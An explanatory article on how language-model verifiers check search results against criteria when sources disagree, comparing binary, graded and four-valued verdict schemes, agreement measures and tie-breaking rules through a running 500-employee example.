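# How language models verify search results when sources conflict: graded verdicts and yes-or-no verdicts

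## How a language model checks search results against a criterion

Search-result verification uses a language model to check whether the documents a search returned meet a stated condition, called a criterion, or support a stated claim. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a written instruction, called the prompt. A model used for verification is called a verifier. Its prompt contains the criterion and one or more retrieved passages, and it returns a verdict. Some verifiers may only answer yes or no (a binary verdict), while others choose among three or more options (a graded verdict).

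The task comes up in several places. Exa, a search company, sells a product that finds companies, people or papers matching a description. According to Exa's *Websets Reference (For Your Coding Agent)*, a customer can attach up to five criteria to a search, and the system checks each result against them before adding it to the list. AI assistants that answer questions from retrieved documents attach citations to their sentences, and a verifier can test whether a cited document supports its sentence. Fact-checking systems collect evidence from the web on a public claim and then judge the claim. To grade a long research report, a verifier tests whether the report contains each key fact on an examiner's list.

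In an invented example, a user wants companies that meet the criterion "has at least 500 employees". For one company, the search returns an older regulatory filing that lists 480 employees, the company's own web page, which says "over 500", and a recent news report that gives 620. Most people would probably answer yes and mention the filing. A verifier's answer depends on how its designers set up each step of the check and which answers they allow.

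### From criterion to verdict

Checking starts with the wording of the criterion, which may combine several claims or leave out necessary context. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Its annotators first split claims with separable parts, such as one about productivity rising in both Scotland and Wales. They then added missing context, because nobody can check "Israel already had 50% of its population vaccinated" without knowing when someone said it. Similarly, the criterion "has at least 500 employees" doesn't specify a date or whether contractors and subsidiaries count. Some apparent disagreement between sources may come from this vagueness.

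The next step is retrieval. The AVeriTeC annotators used a search bar that showed only pages published before the claim. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes the dataset's store of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim, which automated systems can use instead of a live search. A citation check may need no search, since the answer already names the document it cites. *CiteCheck* (2026) addresses a different citation problem, bibliographic references that a language model may have made up. The system looks up the closest real publication and has a model compare the two records, so that the result does not depend on the model's memory.

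The verifier then judges the passages, either one by one or all together. The best-documented example of one-by-one judging comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. Its RAG Track tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves documents and writes a cited answer from them. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one answer sentence and one cited passage per prompt. They had also tried several passages at once and found, anecdotally, that single passages worked better. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, far more than the human judges had the budget to read, so both the judges and GPT-4o assessed only the first. A sentence can therefore score badly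 even if its second citation fully supports it, and the data cannot show whether two cited passages conflict.

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) instead uses one call to check a candidate against every requirement, with a catalogue of numbered evidence in the prompt. The system audits solutions proposed by AI agents, not search results. Separate judgments leave a clear record of what each source supports, but no single call contains both sides of a disagreement. With everything in one prompt, the model can consider that the filing reporting 480 employees is the oldest of the three sources, but the reader has only the model's stated reasoning to show how it weighed them.

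A model that judges several criteria or sources separately needs a way to combine the judgments. Farzi (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, divides the relevance of a passage into exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit, and a model grades each from 0 to 3 in its own prompt. Another prompt can turn the four grades into an overall label, or the grades can be added: a sum of 10 to 12 becomes a 3, 7 to 9 a 2, 5 or 6 a 1, and anything lower a 0. Farzi tuned those cut-offs on held-out data to match human judgments as closely as possible. To combine judgments of different sources, designers use rules such as a majority vote or a preference for the newest source. They can also combine the verdicts of several verifiers. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, takes the majority vote of three model judges and uses "conflicting" to break ties.

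The verdict usually comes with supporting information. Exa returns "yes", "no" or "unclear" for each criterion, with a short explanation and references to the pages used. *LLM-as-an-Improver* has the model write one letter as its verdict, then produces a graded score from the probabilities the model gave to each of the three permitted letters at that position.

### The labels a verifier can return

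Binary verdicts are the simplest to state. In OpenAI's developer guide *Evaluating Web Search Quality with a Custom Dataset*, the model is prompted to grade a web search "pass" or "fail" against a known correct answer. Binary verdicts also suit filtering, such as deciding whether a company belongs on a list.

The TREC RAG Track uses three ordered levels of support. Full support means the cited passage backs everything in the answer sentence, partial support means it backs some of it, and no support means the passage is irrelevant and backs none of it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that was rated partial support. According to the answer sentence, Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonates and racial inequality remains a critical concern. The cited passage covered Robinson's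 entry into baseball as part of a history of integration in sport.

The organisers score full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. An answer might have three sentences, one fully supported by its citation, one partially supported and one without a citation. Its weighted precision, the average over citations, is then 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and its weighted recall, the average over sentences, is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. The 2025 track kept the three levels and used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B as its automatic judge. It also graded whole answers by the key facts they contained, but counted only full support, which made the graded labels binary in that score.

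None of the TREC levels records contradiction, which matters a good deal when sources conflict. A filing that lists 480 employees is highly relevant to the claim that a company has at least 500, but the only level left for it is "no support", which is defined as an irrelevant passage.

AVeriTeC fills that gap by sorting claims into four categories: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Refuted claims make up 62.0% of the 1,000 test claims, largely because journalists tend to investigate false or misleading claims. Another 25.5% are supported, 6.3% are conflicting and 6.2% lack enough evidence. To label each claim, one annotator gathered evidence in the form of questions and answers and gave a verdict, and a second annotator gave another verdict after seeing only that evidence. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps. If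 the verdicts still differed, Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped the claim, so the dataset lacks some of the cases on which careful readers disagree most.

Numeric scales allow labels to be chosen after scoring. The 2025 TREC track grades search hits from 0 to 4 by how many subtopics of the request a passage covers, with 2 for one subtopic and 4 for four or more. *CiteCheck* has the model score how well a reference matches a real publication from 0 to 10, and two thresholds turn the score into a label. Its developers can change the thresholds without running the model again.

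| Scheme | Labels | Example of use | Possible result for the 500-employee criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | pass, fail | OpenAI | pass, or fail if the filing decides |
| Three ordered levels | full, partial, no support | Thakur and colleagues | one label per source: no support, full, full |
| Four kinds | supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting | Schlichtkrull and colleagues | conflicting, or supported if the filing counts as out of date |
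| Numeric scale | 0 to 10, then thresholds | *CiteCheck* | perhaps a 7, with the label depending on the cut-offs |

### Three things a middle label can mean

Labels between yes and no, such as "partial", "mixed", "unclear" and "unknown", can describe quite different situations, though they are easy to treat as interchangeable.

The sources may establish only part of the criterion. If the user had asked for at least 500 employees and headquarters in Germany, and the search had confirmed the headcount but found nothing on the location, "partially met" would be accurate. The label fits the plain 500-employee criterion poorly, because that criterion has only one part. Schemes without a partial label have to use another label for partly supported claims. Under the AVeriTeC guidelines, annotators label an inseparable claim "not enough evidence" if one part is supported and another lacks evidence.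 At TREC, the same claim would get "partial support".

The sources may also disagree, as the three headcounts do. AVeriTeC's "conflicting" label covers this case, but it also covers claims that are true but misleading, like "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. It can also cover claims that leave out a recent change, as when a politician now supports a policy but used to oppose it. A company that has grown from 480 employees to 620 fits that last description fairly well. An annotator following the guidelines could label it "conflicting" even if every source agreed on its current size, which wouldn't help a user looking for large companies.

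Finally, the verifier may be unsure. *PatchScout* (2026) presents a system for collecting web data on a theme, in which a model matches websites to a list of known organisations. The model returns "match", "no-match" or "uncertain", and it can also flag a case for manual review. It flagged 14 cases, which the researchers reviewed by hand along with 48 others in which it had proposed an organisation outside its list of candidates. An "uncertain" verdict reflects how this verifier read the pages on this occasion, and a stronger model might reach a firm verdict from the same pages. But a stronger model cannot remove a conflict between sources, such as the different numbers in the filing and the news report.

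Many schemes don't distinguish these meanings. The prompt in *LLM-as-an-Improver* has the model answer "unknown" when evidence is missing, ambiguous, out of date or wrongly cited. That is reasonable if the only question is whether a candidate solution has been proved to work. It is less useful for deciding what to do next, since missing evidence calls for another search, while an ambiguous passage calls for a closer reading or a more precise criterion. *CiteCheck* distinguishes at least one pair of meanings by asking the model for a confidence level as well as a score. A reference can then get a middling score with high confidence because the paper clearly exists but some details in the reference are clearly wrong.

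### Why "conflicting" is not halfway between yes and no

In the 1970s, the logician Nuel Belnap showed why verdicts don't all fit on a line from "no" to "yes" with "conflicting" in the middle. He imagined a computer that answers questions from what several informants, who may contradict each other, have told it. For any statement, the computer may have been told that it is true, that it is false, both, or neither.

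These four values have two separate orderings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* calls the truth order and the information order. In *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), the truth order has "false" at the bottom, "true" at the top, and "both" and "neither" in between, with neither of those two ranked above the other. The information order, which that paper calls the knowledge order, has "neither" at the bottom, "true" and "false" above it, and "both" at the top. A company with three conflicting headcounts ("both") and a company with no headcount ("neither") are therefore in the middle of the truth order but at opposite ends of the information order. If a verifier gives each company 0.5, the score doesn't show whether it found conflicting evidence or none.

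One remedy is to ask the model two questions instead of one. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, ask a model whether it can verify a statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. They treat two yeses as a contradiction and two noes as a lack of knowledge. Their experiments rely on what the model learned in training rather than on retrieved sources, though the same questions could be asked about a set of passages. In their example, the model could neither verify nor refute the statement that America was discovered in 1492, because there are different views on who discovered America. Allen and colleagues class this as incomplete knowledge, but others might call it a conflict, so asking two questions does not by itself guarantee that disagreement will produce two yeses.

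Xu calls "supported" and "refuted" directional verdicts, since they take a side, and "conflicting" and "insufficient" non-directional ones. Xu argues that more retrieval can in principle fix insufficient evidence but cannot resolve a conflict, because nothing was missing. This seems slightly too strong for search results, since a new filing from this year could well settle the headcount of the company with three conflicting figures. But settling it takes a source that explains why the others differ, whereas any decent source would help for the company with no headcount.

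Designers who adopt Belnap's four values for a verifier still need their own rules for combining them when a criterion has several parts. If one part lacks evidence, Belnap's logic and the AVeriTeC guidelines both give "neither" (not enough evidence) when the other part is supported and "false" (refuted) when it is refuted. But Belnap's logic also gives "false" when one part is "both" (conflicting evidence) and the other is "neither". The company with conflicting headcounts and an unknown location would therefore fail the test of 500 employees and headquarters in Germany, although two of its three headcounts meet the first condition and no source places its headquarters outside Germany.

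### Measuring agreement

Researchers test a verifier by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, usually assigned by people. They also compare different people's labels with one another to see how reliable the reference labels are. Most of the reported results use one of four measures.

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. In one comparison by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4o and a human judge both chose full support for 30.4% of sentences, partial support for 11.9% and no support for 13.7%, so their raw agreement was 56%.

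Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance. It is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree perfectly. If two raters each answer "met" for 80% of cases and agree on 84%, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. If each had answered "met" for half the cases, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

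Other versions of kappa estimate chance agreement differently, and the choice can affect how reliable a dataset's labels look. When a second set of annotators relabelled 100 AVeriTeC claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues obtained 0.619 with a version that treats all four labels as equally likely by chance, and 0.503 with Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for how common each label is. Both figures correspond to raw agreement of about 71%.

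Weighted kappa measures agreement on ordered labels and penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Suppose two raters each use full, partial and no support a third of the time and agree on 76% of cases, which gives an ordinary kappa of 0.64. Suppose also that a one-step disagreement counts half as much as a two-step one. Weighted kappa is then 0.73 if all their disagreements are one step apart, and 0.46 if they are all between full and no support. The labels need an order for this to work, and there is no agreed number of steps between "conflicting" and "not enough evidence", so any weights for them would be arbitrary.

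Macro-F1 is the plain average of a verifier's F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the verifier's uses of the label were right) and recall (how many of the cases that deserved the label got it). If 90 of 100 companies meet a criterion and a verifier answers "met" every time, it is right 90% of the time. Its F1 is 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

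Macro-F1 can also rise because a system answers fewer cases. Allen and colleagues report a gain of roughly 6 percentage points from asking two questions instead of one, but their method gives no verdict when the two answers are inconsistent or uncertain. On the AVeriTeC test claims, macro-F1 penalizes a verifier that never returns "conflicting" much more than plain accuracy does. Such a verifier could still be right on 93.7% of the claims, but its macro-F1 would stay below 0.75.

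## How verifiers handle sources that disagree

A verifier that finds evidence both for and against a criterion being met can choose a side or report the disagreement. The better choice depends largely on why the sources differ. A number may have changed since an old page went online, two pages may count different things, researchers may disagree, or one page may be wrong.

### Five kinds of disagreement

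*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the relations among search results into five kinds and proposes a way to handle each. Its benchmark has 458 search queries, each with about nine Google results. Two annotators labelled each query's kind of conflict and discussed their differences, and a third then reviewed the label. The table illustrates the five kinds with invented headcounts.

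| Kind | Queries | Headcount example | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | One page gives 620, another "more than 600" | Answer directly, without hedging |
| Complementary information | 115 | One page counts the parent company's staff, another the whole group's | Combine the answers without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Two analysts estimate a secretive company's headcount by different methods | Summarise both sides neutrally |
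| Outdated information | 62 | 480 two years ago, 620 now | Prefer the newer figure, perhaps mentioning the older one |
| Misinformation | 5 | One page prints 6,200 by mistake | Ignore the unreliable page |

Complementary answers are hard to tell apart from conflicting opinions. Cattan and colleagues had annotators ask whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once. Someone could agree both that buses are faster than driving and that driving is faster, because it depends on the city, so those answers are complementary. The claims that humans are fundamentally good and that they are fundamentally evil are conflicting opinions, because nobody could reasonably hold both.

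Some conflicts disappear when the reader sees more text. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", Google's short snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car. Cattan and colleagues therefore supplied a longer extract from each page. A verifier that reads only snippets will probably report some conflicts that the full pages would resolve.

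The counts in the table depend on how the researchers chose their queries, so they do not show how common each kind of conflict is in ordinary searches. Misinformation was rare partly because search engines rank unreliable pages low. A verifier that checks company data would presumably encounter a lot of outdated information and few conflicting opinions.

### How well models identify the kind

Cattan and colleagues gave five language models the definitions, with examples, and asked them to name the kind of conflict for each query. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B to 65.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answering "no conflict" every time would have scored 35%.

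They also had models answer the queries, and used another model to judge whether each answer followed the proposed way of handling the conflict. With an ordinary prompt, between 59.4% and 68.3% of answers did. Telling the model the correct kind of conflict raised the share by about 24 percentage points on average. Having the model predict the kind before answering raised it by about 9 points. The models could mostly follow the right policy once they knew which one applied, so much of the difficulty is in identifying the kind of conflict.

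Having the model first predict the kind of conflict had the largest effect on contested questions. By default, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on handled only 36.2% of them in the proposed way. It usually erred by presenting one viewpoint, or by presenting several while clearly favouring one. The prediction step raised the figure to 73.3%. On queries without conflict, the same step lowered it slightly, from 78.4% to 74.7%. Asking a model to look for conflict may make it hedge a little more when the sources agree.

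Many of these failures were in how the models presented their answers. When a query had a single correct answer, the models' answers included it 86% to 94% of the time under every prompt. One answer about a television series gave the right premiere date, then added a wrong release date from another page as if both were true. A verifier that returns a label can't combine two dates this way, so these scores are only a rough guide to how often it would choose the wrong label.

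Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested whether a cheaper type of model, called a decision model, could diagnose why sources conflict. A decision model reads a text and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option without writing anything. The researchers ran all 11 decision models available for the task from one commercial service in October 2026. They used 406 of the benchmark's queries and copied the earlier study's instructions word for word.

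| System | Accuracy in identifying the kind |
|---|---|
| 11 decision models | 50.0% to 67.0%, median 62.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0% |

Of the 11 decision models, two were significantly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash, eight were statistically tied with it and one was worse. The decision models that charged a fee cost at most $0.41 per thousand queries, compared with $1.66 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Matching the best result of the 2025 study therefore doesn't require a text-writing language model. However, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash was significantly more accurate than eight of the decision models.

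Khatri and colleagues also tested combinations in which Gemini 3.8 Flash handled the quarter of queries each decision model was least confident about. Eight of the 11 combinations were statistically tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost. With only 406 queries, the comparison could miss a real difference of a few points.

Splitting the diagnosis into yes-or-no questions made every decision model less accurate. The questions included whether the results gave different answers and whether all of those answers could be correct. One model answered yes to the second question almost as often for contested topics as for complementary answers, and so labelled 89 of 102 contested queries as complementary. Changing how the answers were combined recovered most of the lost accuracy for some models, but it made none of them significantly more accurate than the single question did.

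It is less clear how much an imperfect diagnosis helps the final answer. Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers with and without a prediction of the kind of conflict. By one model judge's ratings, the predictions raised the share of properly handled answers from 87.9% to 91.6%, but a second judge's ratings showed no gain. Supplying the correct kind improved the results by both judges' ratings. Even with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a verifier that picks its tie-breaking rule by the kind of conflict would start from the wrong diagnosis in about three cases out of ten.

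### Resolving a conflict or preserving it

A verifier can resolve a conflict between sources if it has a reason to prefer one source or a reading that makes them compatible. It can then return a verdict for or against the claim. It can also preserve the conflict by returning a verdict that records evidence on both sides. The approach Cattan and colleagues propose resolves conflicts caused by outdated information or misinformation and preserves conflicts of opinion.

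A verifier can resolve a conflict in its verdict and still report it in a written explanation. Suppose it returns "met" for the company with three headcounts and mentions the filing of 480 in its explanation. A person reading the explanation learns that the sources disagree, but a program that filters companies by verdict uses only the resolved answer, "met".

Conflicts between sources are usually resolved by comparing their dates, scope and credibility. For example, a company filing and a news report may give different staff numbers. If the filing is two years older, the company may have grown since. If the filing counts only permanent staff and the report includes contractors, both can be right. If a figure comes from an anonymous forum post, there may be little reason to take it seriously.

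Designers disagree about which conflicts to resolve. Cattan and colleagues think a model should prefer the latest information when an answer has changed, but the AVeriTeC guidelines allow a verdict of "conflicting" for a claim that leaves out a recent change. The difference makes some sense, because a person who asks how many employees a company has wants the current number, while a fact-checker may want to warn readers that a technically true claim leaves something out.

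A model can also choose a side without adequately explaining why. In *ECon*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024) gave two Anthropic models 120 questions, each with two passages that supported different answers. Claude 3 Sonnet picked one answer without a reasonable explanation in 23.7% of cases, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so in 38.1%. In other cases the models declined to answer, accepted both answers, or gave a reason based on the sources or on their own knowledge.

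Cheng and colleagues first asked each question without any passages and checked whether the model's answer matched one of the two passages. When it did, unexplained choices rose from 20.8% to 28.3% for Sonnet and from 34.9% to 45.7% for Haiku. Some of these choices may therefore have come from the model's memory without the written reasoning showing it. That would be a poor way to check a headcount, because the model's memory may be older than any of the retrieved pages.

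Cheng and colleagues considered it most objective to decline to answer or to accept both answers, and called it risky to choose by a source's reliability. This seems too strict for search results. Another language model wrote their passages, whereas a real page often has a publisher and a date that give a good reason to choose. The percentages also come from two 2024 models and don't show how often current ones behave this way.

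The same study tested whether models notice conflicts. When OpenAI's GPT-4 flagged two passages as contradictory, it was right more than 90% of the time, but it missed about three in ten of the contradictory pairs. In another test, which used passages containing four facts each, GPT-4 detected 70.6% of the pairs that differed on one fact and 98.0% of those that differed on two. A verifier that misses a conflict will probably return a directional verdict, and its explanation won't show that another source disagreed.

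### Dates and credibility as tie-breakers

When a verifier prefers the newest source, the date that matters is that of the fact, which may differ from the date of the page. A company can update its website every week and leave a three-year-old headcount on it. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) rate web pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including freshness, which reflects how recently someone updated or maintained the page. When they compared a model's scores with those of two graduate students on 45 pages, the model's average error was largest for freshness, at 0.91 points, and less than half that for the authority of the website.

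Adding dates to the prompt may not help either. Khatri and colleagues removed every publication date from the search results, and in a separate test told the models how recent each result was. Neither change significantly affected any decision model's accuracy. The researchers suggest that models recognise old information from its wording, such as "former" or "as of", and from the conflicting values. They tested only whether models could identify the kind of conflict, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model will apply a date rule just because it has the dates. It may be safer to have the model extract each figure with the date it refers to and let ordinary code find the newest.

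*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) distinguishes presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a type of source, from reputed credibility, which rests on third-party reports, and applies the distinction to language models. For example, a regulator's website has presumed credibility because it belongs to a government. A newspaper has reputed credibility if an independent organisation has checked its record and rated it well.

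In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how source ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check affect fact-checking. They collected claims for which Google returned both supporting and opposing pages, such as the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had retired from international football over remarks by the French president. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 claims, of which 236 were false and 51 true. The researchers then asked three open-weight models for yes-or-no verdicts, with and without the ratings.

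They also tried a majority vote, in which a model judged each paragraph separately and the most common answer became the verdict. All three models scored 82.9% on accuracy, barely above the 82.2% that answering "no" every time would score. Macro-F1 was only 49.1%. The vote identified very few of the true claims, even though each of them had some supporting evidence.

Ratings helped most when the model was given them next to each paragraph as it wrote its answer. On the human-checked claims, this raised the accuracy of direct answers by 0.7 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the model. For answers with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose by up to 3.1 points and macro-F1 by up to 4.5. These gains are modest for a dataset made up entirely of conflicts, and more explicit instructions to discard unreliable sources did not consistently increase them.

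Using credibility earlier in the process often lowered accuracy. When Ge and colleagues added a credibility score to the ranking that selected paragraphs, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 3.8 points for all three models. Removing pages from low-rated sources made little difference with the expert ratings, but it lowered one model's accuracy by 5.6 points when automatically generated descriptions filled in for missing ratings. Ge and colleagues point out that a credible page may not contain the relevant passage, and that a model may need access to a misleading page to identify what is wrong with it.

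People sometimes misjudge credibility. The annotators in this study considered 95.8% of mainstream news sources credible or neutral, but they also trusted 69.8% of the sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. If a designer writes "prefer credible sources" in a prompt without defining "credible", the model has to make this difficult judgement.

The study also kept only claims that fact-checkers had found clearly true or clearly false, so one side of every conflict was right. We can therefore learn little from it about conflicts that a careful person would leave open. A rating of a whole publisher also can't show whether a particular figure is current. The filing with 480 employees could be accurate for its date and still be a poor guide to the company's size today.

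### Judging each document before deciding

A verifier can label each document separately before it considers the disagreement. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four open-weight models to do this in three steps.

1. The model gives each document one of three labels: "supports", "partially supports" or "irrelevant". It adds a one-sentence key fact and a rough label for source quality based on the web address. The filing, the company's page and the news report would probably all get "supports" or "partially supports", since each helps to answer the question.
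2. The model compares these notes and picks one of the five kinds of conflict. With 480 in an old filing and 620 in a recent report, "outdated information" seems the natural choice.
3. The model writes an answer with a citation for each sentence, or a fixed refusal if the evidence is insufficient. Here it should give 620, and could mention the older figure.

Like the TREC levels, the labels in the first step do not include "contradicts". That works for an open question, because documents with different answers can all be useful, and the conflict appears when the model compares them. A verifier that uses this method for yes-or-no criteria needs "contradicts" as a fourth label.

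Training on these steps greatly improved the models' decisions about when to answer. In 128 of the benchmark's 736 examples, the documents can't support an answer. Mishra and colleagues measured F1 for refusing to answer across three prompts of different lengths. The untrained models scored at most 0.429, and the trained ones scored at least 0.826.

Training did not reliably help the models find the right answer. On questions with a single correct answer, the trained version did better than the untrained one in 7 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce. So the method seems good at teaching a model to recognise when the evidence is too thin, but there's much less sign that it helps a model decide which conflicting source to believe. It also made two of the models' outputs about ten times longer than training on answers alone did. A panel of language models produced the training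 labels, though human reviewers agreed with them on 92% of a sample of 100.

Another approach leaves the final check to fixed rules. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier that reads up to eight passages together. It marks whether each one supports or refutes the claim, states its confidence, and gives an overall verdict. A program then checks whether the verdict is consistent with what the verifier marked. For example, "supported" needs at least one supporting passage with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and if some passages support the claim while others refute it, the verdict must be "conflicting". If a verdict breaks a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information".

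These rules can catch a real inconsistency and still produce the wrong verdict. In one case, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found a passage that refuted this and reasoned correctly to that conclusion, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", although the evidence was complete.

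This happened repeatedly. With a 9-billion-parameter model as the judge, 34 claims that were clearly true or false received "not enough information", even though the prompt contained the full reference evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33, the model itself had chosen neither true nor false. In the other 18, it had chosen one and the rules overturned its verdict. On 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points to 65.0%, slightly below the 66% that answering "refuted" every time would have scored. The researchers had used these claims while developing the system, so the exact figures may differ on new claims.

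In the headcount example, the model might mark the news report as supporting the criterion and the filing as refuting it, then answer "supported". Under the rule about opposing passages, the program would reject that verdict and return "not enough information", so a company with three published headcounts would get the same label as a company with none. Changing the verdict to "conflicting" instead would keep the information the model had already found.

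### When silence is mistaken for contradiction

A source that doesn't mention a fact usually gives no evidence against it, but a verifier may count the omission as a refutation. For example, a company's contact page that lists only office addresses neither supports nor contradicts a headcount of 500. A verifier that counts the page as a "no" will wrongly find that it conflicts with sources that support the figure.

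In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) tried to prevent this mistake in a large-scale check of encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. Their verifier, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, compared individual claims from the articles with Wikipedia and selected websites. Its prompt allowed "refuted" only if the evidence contained a statement logically incompatible with the claim. If the evidence did not address the claim, the verdict had to be "insufficient".

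The prompt included worked examples for the claim that a school was founded in 1920. A source that gives 1850 as the founding year refutes the claim, while one that only describes the school's location and art programmes is insufficient.

Saeed and Razniewski added a second safeguard in the program that read the verdicts. It searched the explanation of every "refuted" verdict for phrases such as "does not mention" or "there is no indication", and changed the verdict to "insufficient" if it found one. It changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. The true number of such mistakes may be higher, since the program could catch only those whose explanations contained one of these phrases.

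A person who checked samples of the verdicts agreed with "refuted" less often than with the other labels. For evidence from Wikipedia, the checker agreed with 81.8% of "refuted" verdicts, 87.9% of "supported" verdicts and 93.9% of "insufficient" verdicts. For evidence from other websites, the checker agreed with 70% of "refuted" verdicts, but that sample had only ten of them.

Separating refuted claims from claims with insufficient evidence can greatly change a verifier's results. In a random sample of articles by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 1.2% of claims were refuted and 30.5% had insufficient evidence. A verifier that counted both groups as refuted would have labeled nearly a third of the claims false.

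The phrase search can also discard a sound refutation. An explanation might read "the filing lists 480 employees and does not mention contractors", and the program would discard it even though the refutation rests on the figure of 480. Also, a source's silence is sometimes informative. If a regulator publishes a complete list of licensed banks and a company isn't on it, that is good evidence that the company has no licence. A rule that always treats silence as "insufficient" would exclude this evidence, so a verifier needs information about which sources are presented as complete.

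Dates make it harder to separate "refuted" from "insufficient". The old filing is logically compatible with the criterion "has at least 500 employees", because the company could have had 480 employees two years ago and have 620 today. Under a strict reading of the LLMpedia rule, the filing would be "insufficient" and the sources would no longer conflict. A verifier that ignores the date would return "refuted".

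### One company, several verdicts

Verifiers that agree on what the sources contain can still reach different verdicts if they use different procedures. The table below uses the earlier example of the older filing with 480 employees, the company's own page with "over 500" and the recent news report with 620. It assumes that the verifier counts the filing as evidence against the criterion, and that the filing is the most credible source because companies can face penalties for false filings. In each of the last two columns, one detail is different.

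| Procedure | At least 500 employees | At least 600 employees | At least 500, but the filing is the newest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any supporting source suffices | met | met | met |
| Majority of sources | met, 2 to 1 | tied, 1 to 1 | met, 2 to 1 |
| Newest source | met | met | not met |
| Most credible source | not met | not met | not met |
| Preserve the conflict | conflicting | conflicting | conflicting |

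In the original case, three procedures return "met", one returns "not met" and one returns "conflicting". When the threshold rises to 600, the majority vote is tied, because "over 500" is compatible with both 550 and 650 employees. If the verifier mistakes "over 500" for a contradiction, the vote becomes 2 to 1 against and the company fails.

If one supporting source is enough for a verdict of "met", the verdict depends on how long the search runs. Each extra page can change "not met" to "met", but never the reverse. This rule may be acceptable for a first list of candidates that someone will check later, but it is a bad way to confirm a claim, since one outdated or mistaken page is enough to get the claim accepted.

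A majority vote can mislead when the sources aren't independent. The journalist may have taken the figure of 620 from the company, in which case the two supporting sources are really one. And if two business directories had copied the old filing, the vote would become 3 to 2 against, even though nobody had counted the employees again.

With a threshold of 500, relying on the newest source gives a sensible answer in both cases. In the original case, the figures are consistent with growth, so "met" is probably right. If the filing is the newest source, the company may have cut jobs since the news report, so "not met" is more likely. Relying on the most credible source gives "not met" both times, which looks like a mistake in the original case because the filing's older figure may be out of date even though the filing is credible.

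Preserving the conflict produces the same label in all three columns, although the evidence supports different conclusions. The label is more useful if the verifier also returns each figure with its date and source, so that a user can see that only the oldest source gives a figure below 500.

None of this helps if the filing and the news report describe the same month. The verifier would then have to check whether they count the same people, for example whether the report includes contractors or staff abroad. If the pages don't make that clear, it could still choose the filing as the more credible source, but it would be assuming that the journalist made a mistake and didn't use a broader definition.

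## The case for yes-or-no verdicts

Some designers want a verifier to answer yes or no even when its sources disagree. They argue that people can label narrow yes-or-no criteria consistently, while a middle label such as "partially met" leaves each rater to decide how much is enough. If a company has 480 employees and the criterion requires 500, one rater might choose "partially met" and another "not met". When reference labels vary like this, researchers can't tell whether a verifier made a mistake or used a different threshold.

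Many checks also end in a yes-or-no decision. A user building a list of companies has to include each one or leave it out, so after a verdict of "partially met" the user still has to choose.

### Why two labels are easier to reproduce

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) present RuVerBench, which tests how well language models check long AI outputs against a rubric (a list of grading criteria), one criterion at a time. They chose yes-or-no criteria because, in their view, these allow reproducible labels. Graded labels would require designing a scale and getting raters to apply it in the same way, which involves more subjective judgement.

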